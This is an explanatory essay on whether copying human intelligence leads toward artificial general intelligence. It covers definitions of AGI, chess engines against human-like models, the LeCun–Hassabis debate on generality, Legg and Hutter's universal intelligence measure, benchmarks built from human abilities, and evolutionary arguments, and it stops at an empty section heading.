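# Whether human intelligence is on the path toward artificial general intelligence

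## Human-level and human-like intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system that can do, or learn to do, roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that people can. Most AI software has a narrower job, such as playing chess or sorting X-ray images. People are the only example of such broad intelligence that anyone has been able to study, and AI researchers have long disagreed about whether to copy it. Some try to, by modelling the brain, by giving machines something like a childhood, or by training them on the record of what people write and do. Others expect machines to reach general ability in other ways. Part of the disagreement is verbal, because people can serve either as a standard for what a machine should be able to do or as a model for how it should work. A machine might well match human abilities while working differently.

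### The name and its meaning

The goal of artificial general intelligence is older than the term. Wang (2007), in the online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence* (last updated in February 2026), writes that AI research began with the goal of building a "thinking machine". Most researchers turned to problems in single domains in the 1970s and 1980s, after several ambitious projects had failed.

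The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper written for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud warned that self-replicating factories and automated arms production would make confrontations between great powers unstable. He defined advanced AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can do the work of a human mind in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations.

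The phrase spread from a different source, a book on broadly capable AI that the researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing in the early 2000s under the working title "Real AI". According to Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he thought that title too controversial and asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-authored, dates it to 2001 and adds that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. In an interview, MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel recalled that the name lacked pizazz, but he liked its echo of "general intelligence", the psychologists' term for what IQ tests are supposed to measure. The book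 came out in November 2006 as *Artificial General Intelligence*, with a 2007 copyright date, and in it Goertzel and Pennachin said they were naming a body of work that had no name.

Their definition required some self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied problems in varied settings, and the ability to learn to solve problems that nobody had foreseen when the system was built. Later definitions put more weight on results. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) quotes OpenAI's charter as an example of a definition by economic value: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Burnell and colleagues propose testing systems on ten faculties, from perception and memory to social cognition, and comparing the scores with those of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Musser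 (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, points out that how well a system performs and how widely it performs are separate measurements. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow. Claims that AGI has already arrived depend heavily on the speaker's definition.

### Two chess players

*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) distinguishes human-level from human-like intelligence. A human-level system achieves as much as people do, by whatever means, while a human-like system works the way people do. A system can have either property without the other, as different chess programs show.

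In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue became the first computer to beat a reigning world chess champion in a match. Deep Blue, like the later program Stockfish, relied on alpha-beta search. The program plays out sequences of legal moves and scores each resulting position. It then carries the scores back to the current position, on the assumption that each side will choose its best reply, and skips any line that is provably worse than one already examined. Human masters choose moves differently, considering a tiny fraction of those lines and relying on their recognition of familiar patterns. Stockfish still drew on human knowledge, since experts wrote the scoring rules it used as late as 2020.

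McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) found in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* that weakening a chess engine to human level did not make it play more like a human. They tested 15 versions of the engine Stockfish, each with a different limit on how far ahead it could search, and counted how often each version chose the move that a real player had made in games from Lichess, a free online chess site. At almost every skill level, the strongest versions predicted people's moves best, although they played far better than those people.

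The same researchers then built Maia, a program meant to play the move that a person would play, mistakes included. Maia is a neural network, a kind of program that learns from examples, in this case human games. It chose its moves without any search. There were nine versions, one for each 100-point band of player ratings from the 1100s to the 1900s, and each was best at predicting the moves of players rated near the band it had learned from. *Maia-2* (Tang et al., 2024) replaced the nine with a single model that adjusts to the ratings of both players. The new model gave higher probabilities than the original to the moves that people actually made, and the improvement was largest on errors and blunders. Engines like Deep Blue were built to win, but a perfect imitation of an 1100-rated player would lose as often as that player does.

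Maia is perhaps human-like only in the moves it chooses, though. People look ahead at least a little before they move, whereas Maia produces its move in one pass through the network.

### Marr's levels

The neuroscientist David Marr supplied the standard vocabulary for this kind of difference in his book *Vision* (1982). He distinguished three levels for describing any system that processes information. The computational level is what the system works out and why. The algorithmic level is the procedure it follows and how it represents its inputs and outputs. The implementational level is the physical machinery. Marr's example was a cash register, which computes sums and can do so with decimal or binary digits, and with gears or transistors.

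A grandmaster and Stockfish face the same problem at the computational level, finding a winning move, but they differ in procedure and hardware. Maia has a different problem, which is to predict the move that a player of a given rating will make. Claims that a machine is human-level belong to the computational level. Burnell and colleagues, citing Marr, deliberately stay at that level because they want to measure what a system can do without prescribing how. Claims that a machine is human-like usually concern its procedure, and sometimes its hardware.

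Errors matter to these claims because they are evidence of how a system reaches its answers. Two adding machines that are always right can't be told apart by their answers, but one that makes mistakes whenever a column adds up to more than nine is probably carrying digits. However, a match in errors does not establish a match in method. The chess engine Maia reproduces many human blunders without looking ahead as humans do.

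### How the systems learn

A neural network, a design loosely inspired by brain cells, consists of simple units arranged in layers. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs x₁, x₂, … by a weight, adds up the results and an offset b, and applies a fixed function f to the total, so its output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are useless. In training, a program compares the network's answer with the desired one and expresses the mismatch as a single number, the loss. It then calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. After many repetitions the network gives good answers, using a procedure that no programmer wrote and that is hard to work out from the weights. The pattern of activity that an input produces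 inside the network is called the network's representation of that input.

Pretraining is the first stage in making a language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT. Software splits a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network reads a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, so the loss is large when that probability was low and close to zero when it was high. No one has to label the data, because the text already includes the next token. Predicting it well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, since the next word may be the capital of Peru or part of the last line of a proof. Pretraining on human text is a form of imitation learning, because the model scores well by continuing a passage as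 its human author did.

A system trained by reinforcement learning doesn't need examples to copy. It acts, receives a reward (a number measuring how well it did), and adjusts its weights to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. This is difficult when the reward comes long after the action that earned it. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, a method called self-play, starting from random play and the rules of the game. Its network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win. A search used those estimates to look ahead, and the network then learned to predict both the moves the search selected and the final results. Developers also apply reinforcement learning to language models after pretraining, with rewards from human ratings or automatic checks, such as whether code passes its tests.

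*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on training. It used one network design, which treats the 64 squares of the chessboard as separate inputs, for both of the jobs described above. One family of networks learned from human blitz games. The largest, Maia-3, picked the move that the human had played in 57.1% of 884,049 test positions, against 52.0% for Maia-2. (A score of 100% is impossible, since players of equal rating choose different moves in the same position.) The other networks learned from games that an engine had played against itself, and were used in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program in the style of AlphaZero. The design raised Leela's strength by over 100 points of Elo, the chess rating scale, on which a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%. Leela went on to beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments. The same architecture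 can therefore produce a good imitator of ordinary players or an engine that no human can beat, depending on whose games it learns from and whether it is combined with search.

In the same comparison, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model not specialized for chess, matched 53.7% of the human moves, more than Maia-2 did. It had access to the earlier moves of each game, an advantage Maia-2 lacked. Still, a system that learns to continue human text evidently picks up other human habits too.

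### Four senses of "on the path"

The claim that human intelligence is on the path to AGI may mean that some particular feature of human intelligence is *necessary* for a system to be general. A single general system without the feature would refute this claim. But if the definition of AGI already includes the feature, the claim is merely true by definition. Subasioglu and Subasioglu define "True Intelligence" by its internal organisation because, they argue, a list of performance targets gives engineers no idea what to build. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note the opposing argument that whether human-like results require human-like processes is an empirical question, which a definition should not settle in advance. The opposing argument seems right, because guidance about what to build, though valuable, has to come from evidence that the design works.

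The claim may instead be that human intelligence is *sufficient*, meaning that a good enough copy of it would be an AGI. That can be true even if nobody ever manages to make such a copy, or if making one costs far more than building AGI another way.

Engineers tend to care about a more modest claim, that the human example is useful because copying it shortens the work. How much it helps can change over time. Human examples might save years at the beginning of a project and hold the system back at the end.

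Finally, human intelligence may be *convergent*, meaning that capable systems come to share its features whether or not anyone copies them, because the problems they face lead to the same solutions. Evidence for this is hard to collect because a language model that reasons as people do may have learned to do so from human text, which would be imitation. Convergence is also weaker than necessity, since even if every AGI that gets built has a feature, some other possible design might do without it.

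These claims are indefinite unless they specify which part of human intelligence is meant. Wang observes that AGI projects have tried to reproduce the brain's structure, human behaviour, practical capabilities, cognitive functions, or general principles of rationality, and that the best way to achieve one of these is usually a poor way to achieve the others. His "capability" goal requires human-level performance but not a human-like method. People's behaviour, internal mechanisms, way of learning, and social life cover most of what an AGI project could imitate. Combining these four objects with the four senses already distinguished gives sixteen separate claims.

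| What one imitates | Necessary | Sufficient | Useful | Convergent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | No system becomes general without human examples | A good enough predictor of what people say and do is an AGI | Human examples save a system from starting with blind trial and error | Systems that never saw human examples come to act as people do |
| Brain mechanism | AGI needs the brain's own kind of machinery | A faithful enough working model of a brain is an AGI | Neuroscience offers designs that engineers would be slow to find alone | Networks that nobody modelled on the brain develop brain-like representations |
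| Way of learning | AGI must learn as children do, from little data and by exploring | A machine that learns as a child does will grow into an AGI | Studies of children suggest methods that need less data | As learners improve, they come to learn as children do |
| Social life | A system that never deals with others cannot become general | Enough interacting agents amount to an AGI | Practice with others teaches some skills faster | Agents that solve problems together develop human-like social skills |

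A person can accept one cell of this table and reject its neighbour without contradiction, because a copy of the brain could be enough for AGI without being the only thing that is. Gubrud did so in his 1997 paper. He rejected the necessity of brain mechanism, writing that AGI systems might be modelled on the human brain but did not have to be. He accepted sufficiency, because he thought that a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass it. He argued that the machine would not tire and would have direct access to fast calculation and databases. Factories could copy it without a twenty-year education, and its components would pass signals a million times faster than neurons. He doubted convergence, expecting real AI systems to be only "roughly anthropomorphic" and to develop through unexpected forms.

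## Whether human intelligence is general

Gubrud believes that a machine copy of human intelligence would be an AGI, which assumes that human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks it isn't. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published interview, he calls human intelligence "very specialized", a set of abilities that happened to help one species survive. If he is right, even a perfect copy of human intelligence would have the same gaps and would not be general.

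### People as specialists

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, gives the fullest version of the argument. It begins with two common reasons for calling people general. An ordinary educated adult can plan, move about, use tools and think abstractly. People can also train for almost any speciality, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues consider both reasons circular, because those who give them draw up the list of tasks from what people can do and then find that people do well on it.

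They cite Moravec's paradox to show how narrow the list is. Walking and seeing feel easy to people but are hard for machines, while chess feels hard but turned out to be comparatively easy to program. They attribute this to natural selection, which refined the skills our ancestors needed to survive. Tasks that use those skills therefore seem simple to us, however much computation they take.

Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. Carlsen represents the limit of what a human can learn about chess, yet it is no longer difficult to write a program that plays far better. They conclude that he is good only by human standards, and that people overrate him because they are all bad at chess. LeCun makes the same point with a $30 gadget that can beat its owner at chess.

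Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the No Free Lunch theorem, according to which no single learning method is best for every problem. They add that a system with a fixed amount of energy will do better on a few tasks if it doesn't spread that energy over infinitely many. Their example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which succeeded because its design and training were specific to that problem. They doubt that a system built both to predict protein shapes and to fold laundry could match it.

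The Carlsen example shows that people are far from the best possible chess players, but it doesn't show that their intelligence is narrow. As Musser points out, level and breadth are separate measurements. Someone who was mediocre at ten thousand unrelated things would be both weak and general. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) used chess to make nearly the opposite point. They wrote that if the rules changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

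### General or universal

The disagreement became public in December 2025, after LeCun said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence was "complete BS". Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both men. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some extent in the problems it learns. But he argued that, in principle, a general architecture can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data, and that both human brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer, which follows fixed rules and has unlimited memory. In response to the chess example, Hassabis said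 that people may play chess imperfectly, but they invented it, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

LeCun called the dispute largely semantic, according to a report on the trading site Webull. He conceded that the brain is in theory Turing complete, meaning it could carry out any computation given unlimited time and memory, but said that under real constraints it is highly inefficient at most computations. Goldfeder and colleagues make the same reply, and add that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions. For example, ten yes-or-no inputs have 1,024 possible combinations, and a function must assign a yes or a no to each, so there are 2^1,024 different functions, a number with 309 digits.

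Hassabis's standard seems too easy to meet. A cheap laptop with enough storage can also run any program, but nobody calls it intelligent for that reason. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran argues that a universal machine usually runs much more slowly than the machine it imitates, and that speed is plausibly part of intelligence. The intelligence might even lie in the code the universal machine runs.

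LeCun's standard has the opposite fault, since nothing could meet it. Any finite computer can also represent only a vanishing share of all functions, so the count gives no reason to think people are narrower than machines could be. It is more useful to compare how many worthwhile problems different systems can handle with realistic resources. By that measure, Hassabis's examples of science and aircraft are better evidence of human generality than his appeal to Turing machines. They also weaken the argument from the $30 gadget, because people designed it. A machine with only human abilities could likewise make up for its poor chess by writing a chess program.

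LeCun and Hassabis are closer in their views on the prospects for machines than their exchange suggests. LeCun told Manyika he had no doubt that machines would eventually be as intelligent as humans in all domains. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026).

### Legg and Hutter's measure

Universal intelligence, the notion that Hassabis accused LeCun of mixing up with the general kind, has an exact definition. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wanted a measure that would apply equally to people, dogs, flies and programs. They collected informal definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers, and condensed them into an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

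Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

The agent π is whatever is taking the test. At each step it receives an observation and a reward, and chooses an action. An environment μ is anything that responds to those actions with new observations and rewards, such as a game of chess that gives a reward for a win. The set E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, so it is at most 1.

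K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts about a million times as much as one with a 30-bit description. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. An intelligent agent that favors simple explanations should do well on average, even if those explanations are sometimes wrong. The weighted sum, Υ(π), is the agent's universal intelligence.

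Deep Blue gets a very low score. It plays chess superbly, but the rules of chess take many bits to describe, so the game has little weight, and Deep Blue scores almost nothing elsewhere. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would beat it, because such a program can pick up simple regularities in many environments. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment it might be in and every future that might follow, gets the highest possible score, but no computer can run it.

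Legg and Hutter were unsure how well people would score. They thought humans would do well in extremely simple environments. But they called the brain "quite specialised" because much of it is set up for the human senses, and they thought some learning algorithms might score higher. Legg, who co-wrote the standard definition of universal intelligence and later co-founded Hassabis's company, had therefore raised the same doubt about people 18 years before LeCun.

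Nobody can settle the matter by calculating the score, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating Υ by testing an agent in a random sample of environments. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and described the task as far from straightforward. The score also depends on the programming language used to measure K, and changing the language can reverse the ranking of two agents. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the formula, so the weights would need another justification.

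### What No Free Lunch assumes

Critics told Legg and Hutter that the No Free Lunch theorem ruled out universal intelligence. David Wolpert's 1996 version of the theorem rests on a symmetry. Suppose a program has seen 1,000 photographs, each labelled "cat" or "dog", and has to label a new one. Suppose also that every possible way of labelling the photographs is equally likely, including ways unrelated to the animals in them. For each labelling that makes the new photograph a cat, another agrees about all the earlier ones but makes the new one a dog. Whatever the program guesses, it will be right in exactly half of these cases, so even the most sophisticated learner averages 50% on new examples, the same as flipping a coin.

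But the assumption that all labellings are equally likely is unrealistic. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (2023) that almost all such labellings are noise, which no program much shorter than the full list of labels could reproduce. At most one string of bits in about 524,000 has a description at least 20 bits shorter than itself. Real data sets, by contrast, compress very well. Goldblum and colleagues ruled out, with extremely high confidence, that the labels in standard image collections were drawn uniformly at random.

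They also tested whether a learner designed for one field works in another. The researchers took convolutional networks, which are designed to recognize images, and gave them tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, rearranged into the shape of pictures. The networks still learned the labels well enough for the researchers to prove limits on their error rates on new data. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, assigned much higher probabilities to number sequences with simple rules. Untrained language models with random weights showed a similar bias. A bias toward simplicity seems to suit many unrelated problems, so the theorem is no obstacle to a broadly capable learner in a world with this much shared structure.

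Legg and Hutter had already answered their critics on this ground, since their formula gives simple environments more weight than complex ones. In his interview with Manyika, LeCun argues from the theorem that any system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. This is true if the number is taken as a share of all conceivable tasks. However, he adds that by any measure of complexity almost everything is random, so nobody would have a reason to learn most of the tasks that people can't learn.

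The argument from limited energy doesn't need the theorem, but it assumes that each task requires its own share of the energy. Pretraining is a counterexample, because learning to predict text prepares a model for translation, programming and much else. But training on several tasks can also make a network worse at some of them, and Goldfeder and colleagues cite research on this "negative transfer". Only experiments can show which effect is larger for a given set of tasks. Their own programme relies on tasks benefiting from shared learning, since they recommend training that gives a system generic knowledge it can later use for many tasks.

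They also count as evidence for specialization networks that send different inputs to different groups of specialized parts. But a system with specialized parts can still be general. Seen from the outside, such a network is a single system that does many things, and so is the brain, which they call "a system of systems".

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to give up AGI as a goal and aim for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI could learn to outperform people at anything they can do, and could also learn useful tasks they can't do. They propose measuring it by how quickly it learns new skills rather than by a checklist, because the list of possible skills is endless.

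They reject the existing definitions of AGI. Hassabis has described AGI as a system able to do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can, which they call inconsistent because the range of tasks humans can do isn't general. They think OpenAI's standard of economically valuable work is impossible to assess because the set of tasks keeps growing. They consider Legg and Hutter's definition unachievable because no finite system could be strong in every computable environment.

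This last criticism fails because the formula is a scale, and two agents can score differently on it even if neither comes near the maximum. Goldfeder and colleagues also claim that Legg and Hutter spoke of universal intelligence because they found human intelligence "far too limited", but in Legg and Hutter's introduction those words describe the view that a machine is intelligent when it displays properties we associate with people.

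SAI has difficulties of its own. It covers everything people can do and more, so it is broader than most of the definitions it would replace. It is more feasible because the system only has to be able to learn each task, and need not have mastered them all at once. But to measure speed of learning, someone has to choose the tasks, and the authors do not specify what makes a task useful. They answer the charge of quibbling over words by arguing that the name of a field's goal affects what people try to build, and that a belief in human generality has led some of them to aim at mimicking humans. This concern is fair, because recorded human behaviour contains no examples of how to do what no human can, so a system that is to go further needs another source of training.

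### Yardsticks made from human abilities

Researchers who want to measure current progress, however, mostly start from human abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the level of its cognitive skills. Its test is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of mental testing. The theory puts a general factor at the top of a hierarchy, broad abilities such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems below it, and dozens of narrow skills at the bottom. The test has ten equally weighted parts, and a score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

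Performance varied widely across the test, which the totals don't show. GPT-5 got full marks in two parts and, like GPT-4, zero in another. A person with the same total would be unlikely to have such uneven scores. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the 57% reflects what its models could do in 2025.

A theory of human abilities can miss skills that matter when testing machines. Psychologists derived the broad abilities by studying how people's scores differ, so a skill that every healthy adult performs equally well tends not to appear in the theory, however hard it may be for a machine. According to Moravec's paradox, machines are likely to fail at these skills. Physical abilities are a partial exception. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarizes a version of the theory with 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and physical coordination.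 Hendrycks and colleagues' ten parts, however, concern digital intelligence without a body.

Burnell and colleagues argue that earlier tests, including this one, cover too little of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. Eight of the ten faculties they identify are basic.

- Perception
- Generation, which means producing outputs such as speech, text and movement
- Attention
- Learning
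- Memory
- Reasoning
- Metacognition, or knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- Executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The proposal is to give people and AI systems the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions, and report the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty. There is no overall score. A system above the human median in all ten faculties would probably do well in many practical settings, while one with a serious weakness in any of them would probably fail at some tasks that most people can do.

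That second prediction is a hypothesis. Burnell and colleagues themselves think it likely that some parts of human cognition won't matter for machines, and that machines will have processes people lack. Their paper profiles imaginary systems, because good tests of attention, metacognition, learning and social cognition are still largely missing.

Percentiles have another limitation, which Legg and Hutter noticed in IQ scores. They rank a performance within a population, so they can't distinguish a machine slightly better than everyone in the sample from one a thousand times better. This matters little if the question is whether AI has reached human level, but it means that comparisons with people can't test LeCun's claim about what lies outside the human range. A high score also can't show that a system is human-like.

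### Claims that AGI has arrived

In February 2026 *Nature* published a commentary by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen, who argued that AGI already exists. They start from the premise, quoted in Daily Nous, that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. We credit other people with general intelligence based only on what they say and do, and the four argue that we should judge machines the same way. They say current language models perform comparably to human experts, which is more than we demand of most people. They mention the view that even humans lack general intelligence, but set it aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI.

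Chen and colleagues dismiss the requirement of a body as bias in favour of humans, since people would call an alien intelligent even if they knew it only by radio. Daniel Story objected in the comments that their own definition was based on human tasks, some of which involve controlling a body. He is right that an alien without motor control might be intelligent and still not meet that definition. Chen and colleagues could reply that motor control isn't a cognitive task, but Burnell and colleagues count movement as a form of generation, while Hendrycks and colleagues leave it out. Whether a chatbot counts as generally intelligent could depend on which approach is used.

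The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting on Daily Nous, criticized the reliance on behaviour as evidence of intelligence. He argued that a large enough look-up table, with a stored answer to every possible question, could pass any typed test without being intelligent, so how a system produces its answers is relevant evidence. He gave the example of a shopper who can recognize fruit at a glance but should stop trusting that glance after learning that many people have been making imitations.

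Legg and Hutter had already considered the look-up table, in an argument by the philosopher Ned Block, and said that they did not care. A table that could solve a huge range of problems in a wide variety of environments would have the ability they wanted to measure. If AGI means an ability, as it usually does, their argument is stronger. But Maudlin's point about evidence still holds. A person who passes a law exam can almost certainly also remember a conversation from the day before, and knowing such things about people lets an examiner infer a lot from a few questions. The same inference is unsafe for a machine, so testers have to check each ability separately.

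In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither statement included a definition or a test. The society, which runs an annual conference on AGI, compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed. OpenAI reports 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Astra had no direct test results for several of the other abilities on the society's list. It did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, but the organizers warned against treating even a perfect score as proof of AGI.

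The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, responding to Huang, cited a test he had devised with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. The test has ten very different tasks, and Marcus and Brundage would take success at eight or more as strong evidence of generality.

Days after Huang and Brockman spoke, OpenAI announced a proposed proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra helped formalize and verify it. The AGI Society cautions that several systems may be able to do together what none of them can do alone. Goldfeder and colleagues would not object to this division of labour, since they want strong specialists that engineers can combine when necessary. The usual definition of AGI, however, requires a single system to have the abilities.

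## The brain as proof, measure and model

Despite its limits, the human brain is still the best example of the abilities that AGI researchers want. Some researchers treat it as proof that an intelligent machine is possible, and others use it to estimate how much computation such a machine will need. Neither use requires the machine to work like a brain. A third group wants to learn how the brain works so that they can build something similar, and the most ambitious of them hope to copy a brain neuron by neuron.

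### What evolution proves

Evolution produced human intelligence without planning or understanding anything, so human engineers, who can do both, should be able to produce it too. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, attribute versions of this argument to the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers's premises are that evolution produced human intelligence mechanically, without miracles, and that if evolution can do that, then people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

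The argument is convincing as a proof of possibility. If the brain is a physical mechanism, then at least one physical mechanism is intelligent. But "before long" also requires that intelligence wasn't extremely hard for evolution to produce. Shulman and Bostrom point out that our own existence may not be evidence of this either way. Suppose workable designs are so rare that human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 of the planets that have life. The inhabitants of that planet would still see that intelligence had evolved there, just as they would if it evolved on most such planets. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some situations contain anyone to observe them.

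Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, as Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand. Either way, each person is in a numbered room. A person who knows this discovers that her room is one of the first ten, and she must judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

According to the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if someone had picked her at random from all the people who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% are if it landed tails, so once she learns that her room is one of those ten, the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, her existence is also evidence that many people exist, so tails is 100 times as likely as heads before she sees her room number. Seeing the number exactly cancels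 this advantage, leaving even odds.

These assumptions lead to very different conclusions about how easily intelligence evolves. Under self-sampling, if an observer compares herself with other evolved intelligent beings, the fact that intelligence evolved on her planet gives her no reason to think it was easy, because all of them find the same thing. Under self-indication, an observer who started out undecided should think easy evolution about 10^1000 times as likely as hard evolution, because it would produce that many more observers. She should remain confident that evolution was easy even if the biological evidence favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that drawing such a strong empirical conclusion from almost no observations may seem objectionable, so they look for evidence that would be useful without the self-indication assumption.

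The evolution of octopuses and crows suggests that memory, learning and tool use are not extremely hard to evolve from a very primitive nervous system. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with such a nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools. Without any training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. These cases are useful evidence because intelligent observers would find intelligence in their own line of descent however rarely it evolved, but would not necessarily find it in other lines.

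Some steps remain uncertain. These animals all inherited nerve cells from the same ancestor, so nerve cells might have taken extraordinary luck to evolve. An octopus's brain might also work in a way that evolution could not extend to human-level intelligence, much as nobody could extend a chess engine into a general reasoner. And the step from crow-level to human-level intelligence has happened only once, although humans may have kept it from happening again by occupying the niche. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence is consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve, but rules out many specific ways it could have been hard. The evolutionary argument should therefore still raise our confidence that human-level AI is feasible.

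Engineers also have an advantage over evolution because they can examine a working brain. This matters most if designs for general intelligence are extremely rare and evolution found one by luck, since copying the known example is then the sensible plan. If such designs are plentiful, engineers can expect to find one without looking at the brain. The selection effect weakens the argument that AGI is easy but strengthens the case for imitating the brain.

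### Birds and aeroplanes

Moravec compared the brain to birds, bats and insects, which showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig use flight to make a different point in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They write that people achieved artificial flight when the Wright brothers and others stopped imitating birds and began to study aerodynamics. Aeronautical engineers don't try to build machines that a pigeon would mistake for another pigeon. By analogy, AI researchers should study the principles of intelligence rather than copy its human form.

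Birds were a useful model for aviation at first, particularly for control, and measurement became more important later. Otto Lilienthal, whose gliders inspired the Wright brothers, had studied storks. Wilbur Wright watched buzzards regain their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and the brothers built wings that twisted. They turned to a wind tunnel in 1901, after their gliders produced less lift than they had expected from Lilienthal's figures. The analogy with flight supports studying the principles of intelligence, but it gives no reason to ignore the brain.

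The analogy with flight also fails in a way that affects Moravec's argument. Flight evolved independently in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, so it can't have been extraordinarily hard to evolve, but human-level intelligence evolved only once.

Another difference is that lift is a force, which engineers could measure without reference to birds. Researchers have no comparable way to measure intelligence, and most of their tests are based on human abilities. Aeroplanes also succeed because people want only some of what birds can do. An airliner doesn't need to land on a twig or find its own food. AGI, as usually defined, is more like a machine that does everything a bird does. Building such a machine without copying a bird is still possible, but the success of aeroplanes is weaker evidence for that.

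In his 1984 paper *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, the philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed a survey of the many possible designs for minds, including those of animals and machines, to find out what each makes possible and where small changes in design lead to large changes in ability. He argued that researchers should stop looking for a single line between things with minds and things without, and he also rejected the idea that minds form a smooth scale. On this view, the brain shows that at least one design for general intelligence works, but it is little guide to how many others there are or whether engineers will reach one of them before they understand the brain.

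### How much computing a brain does

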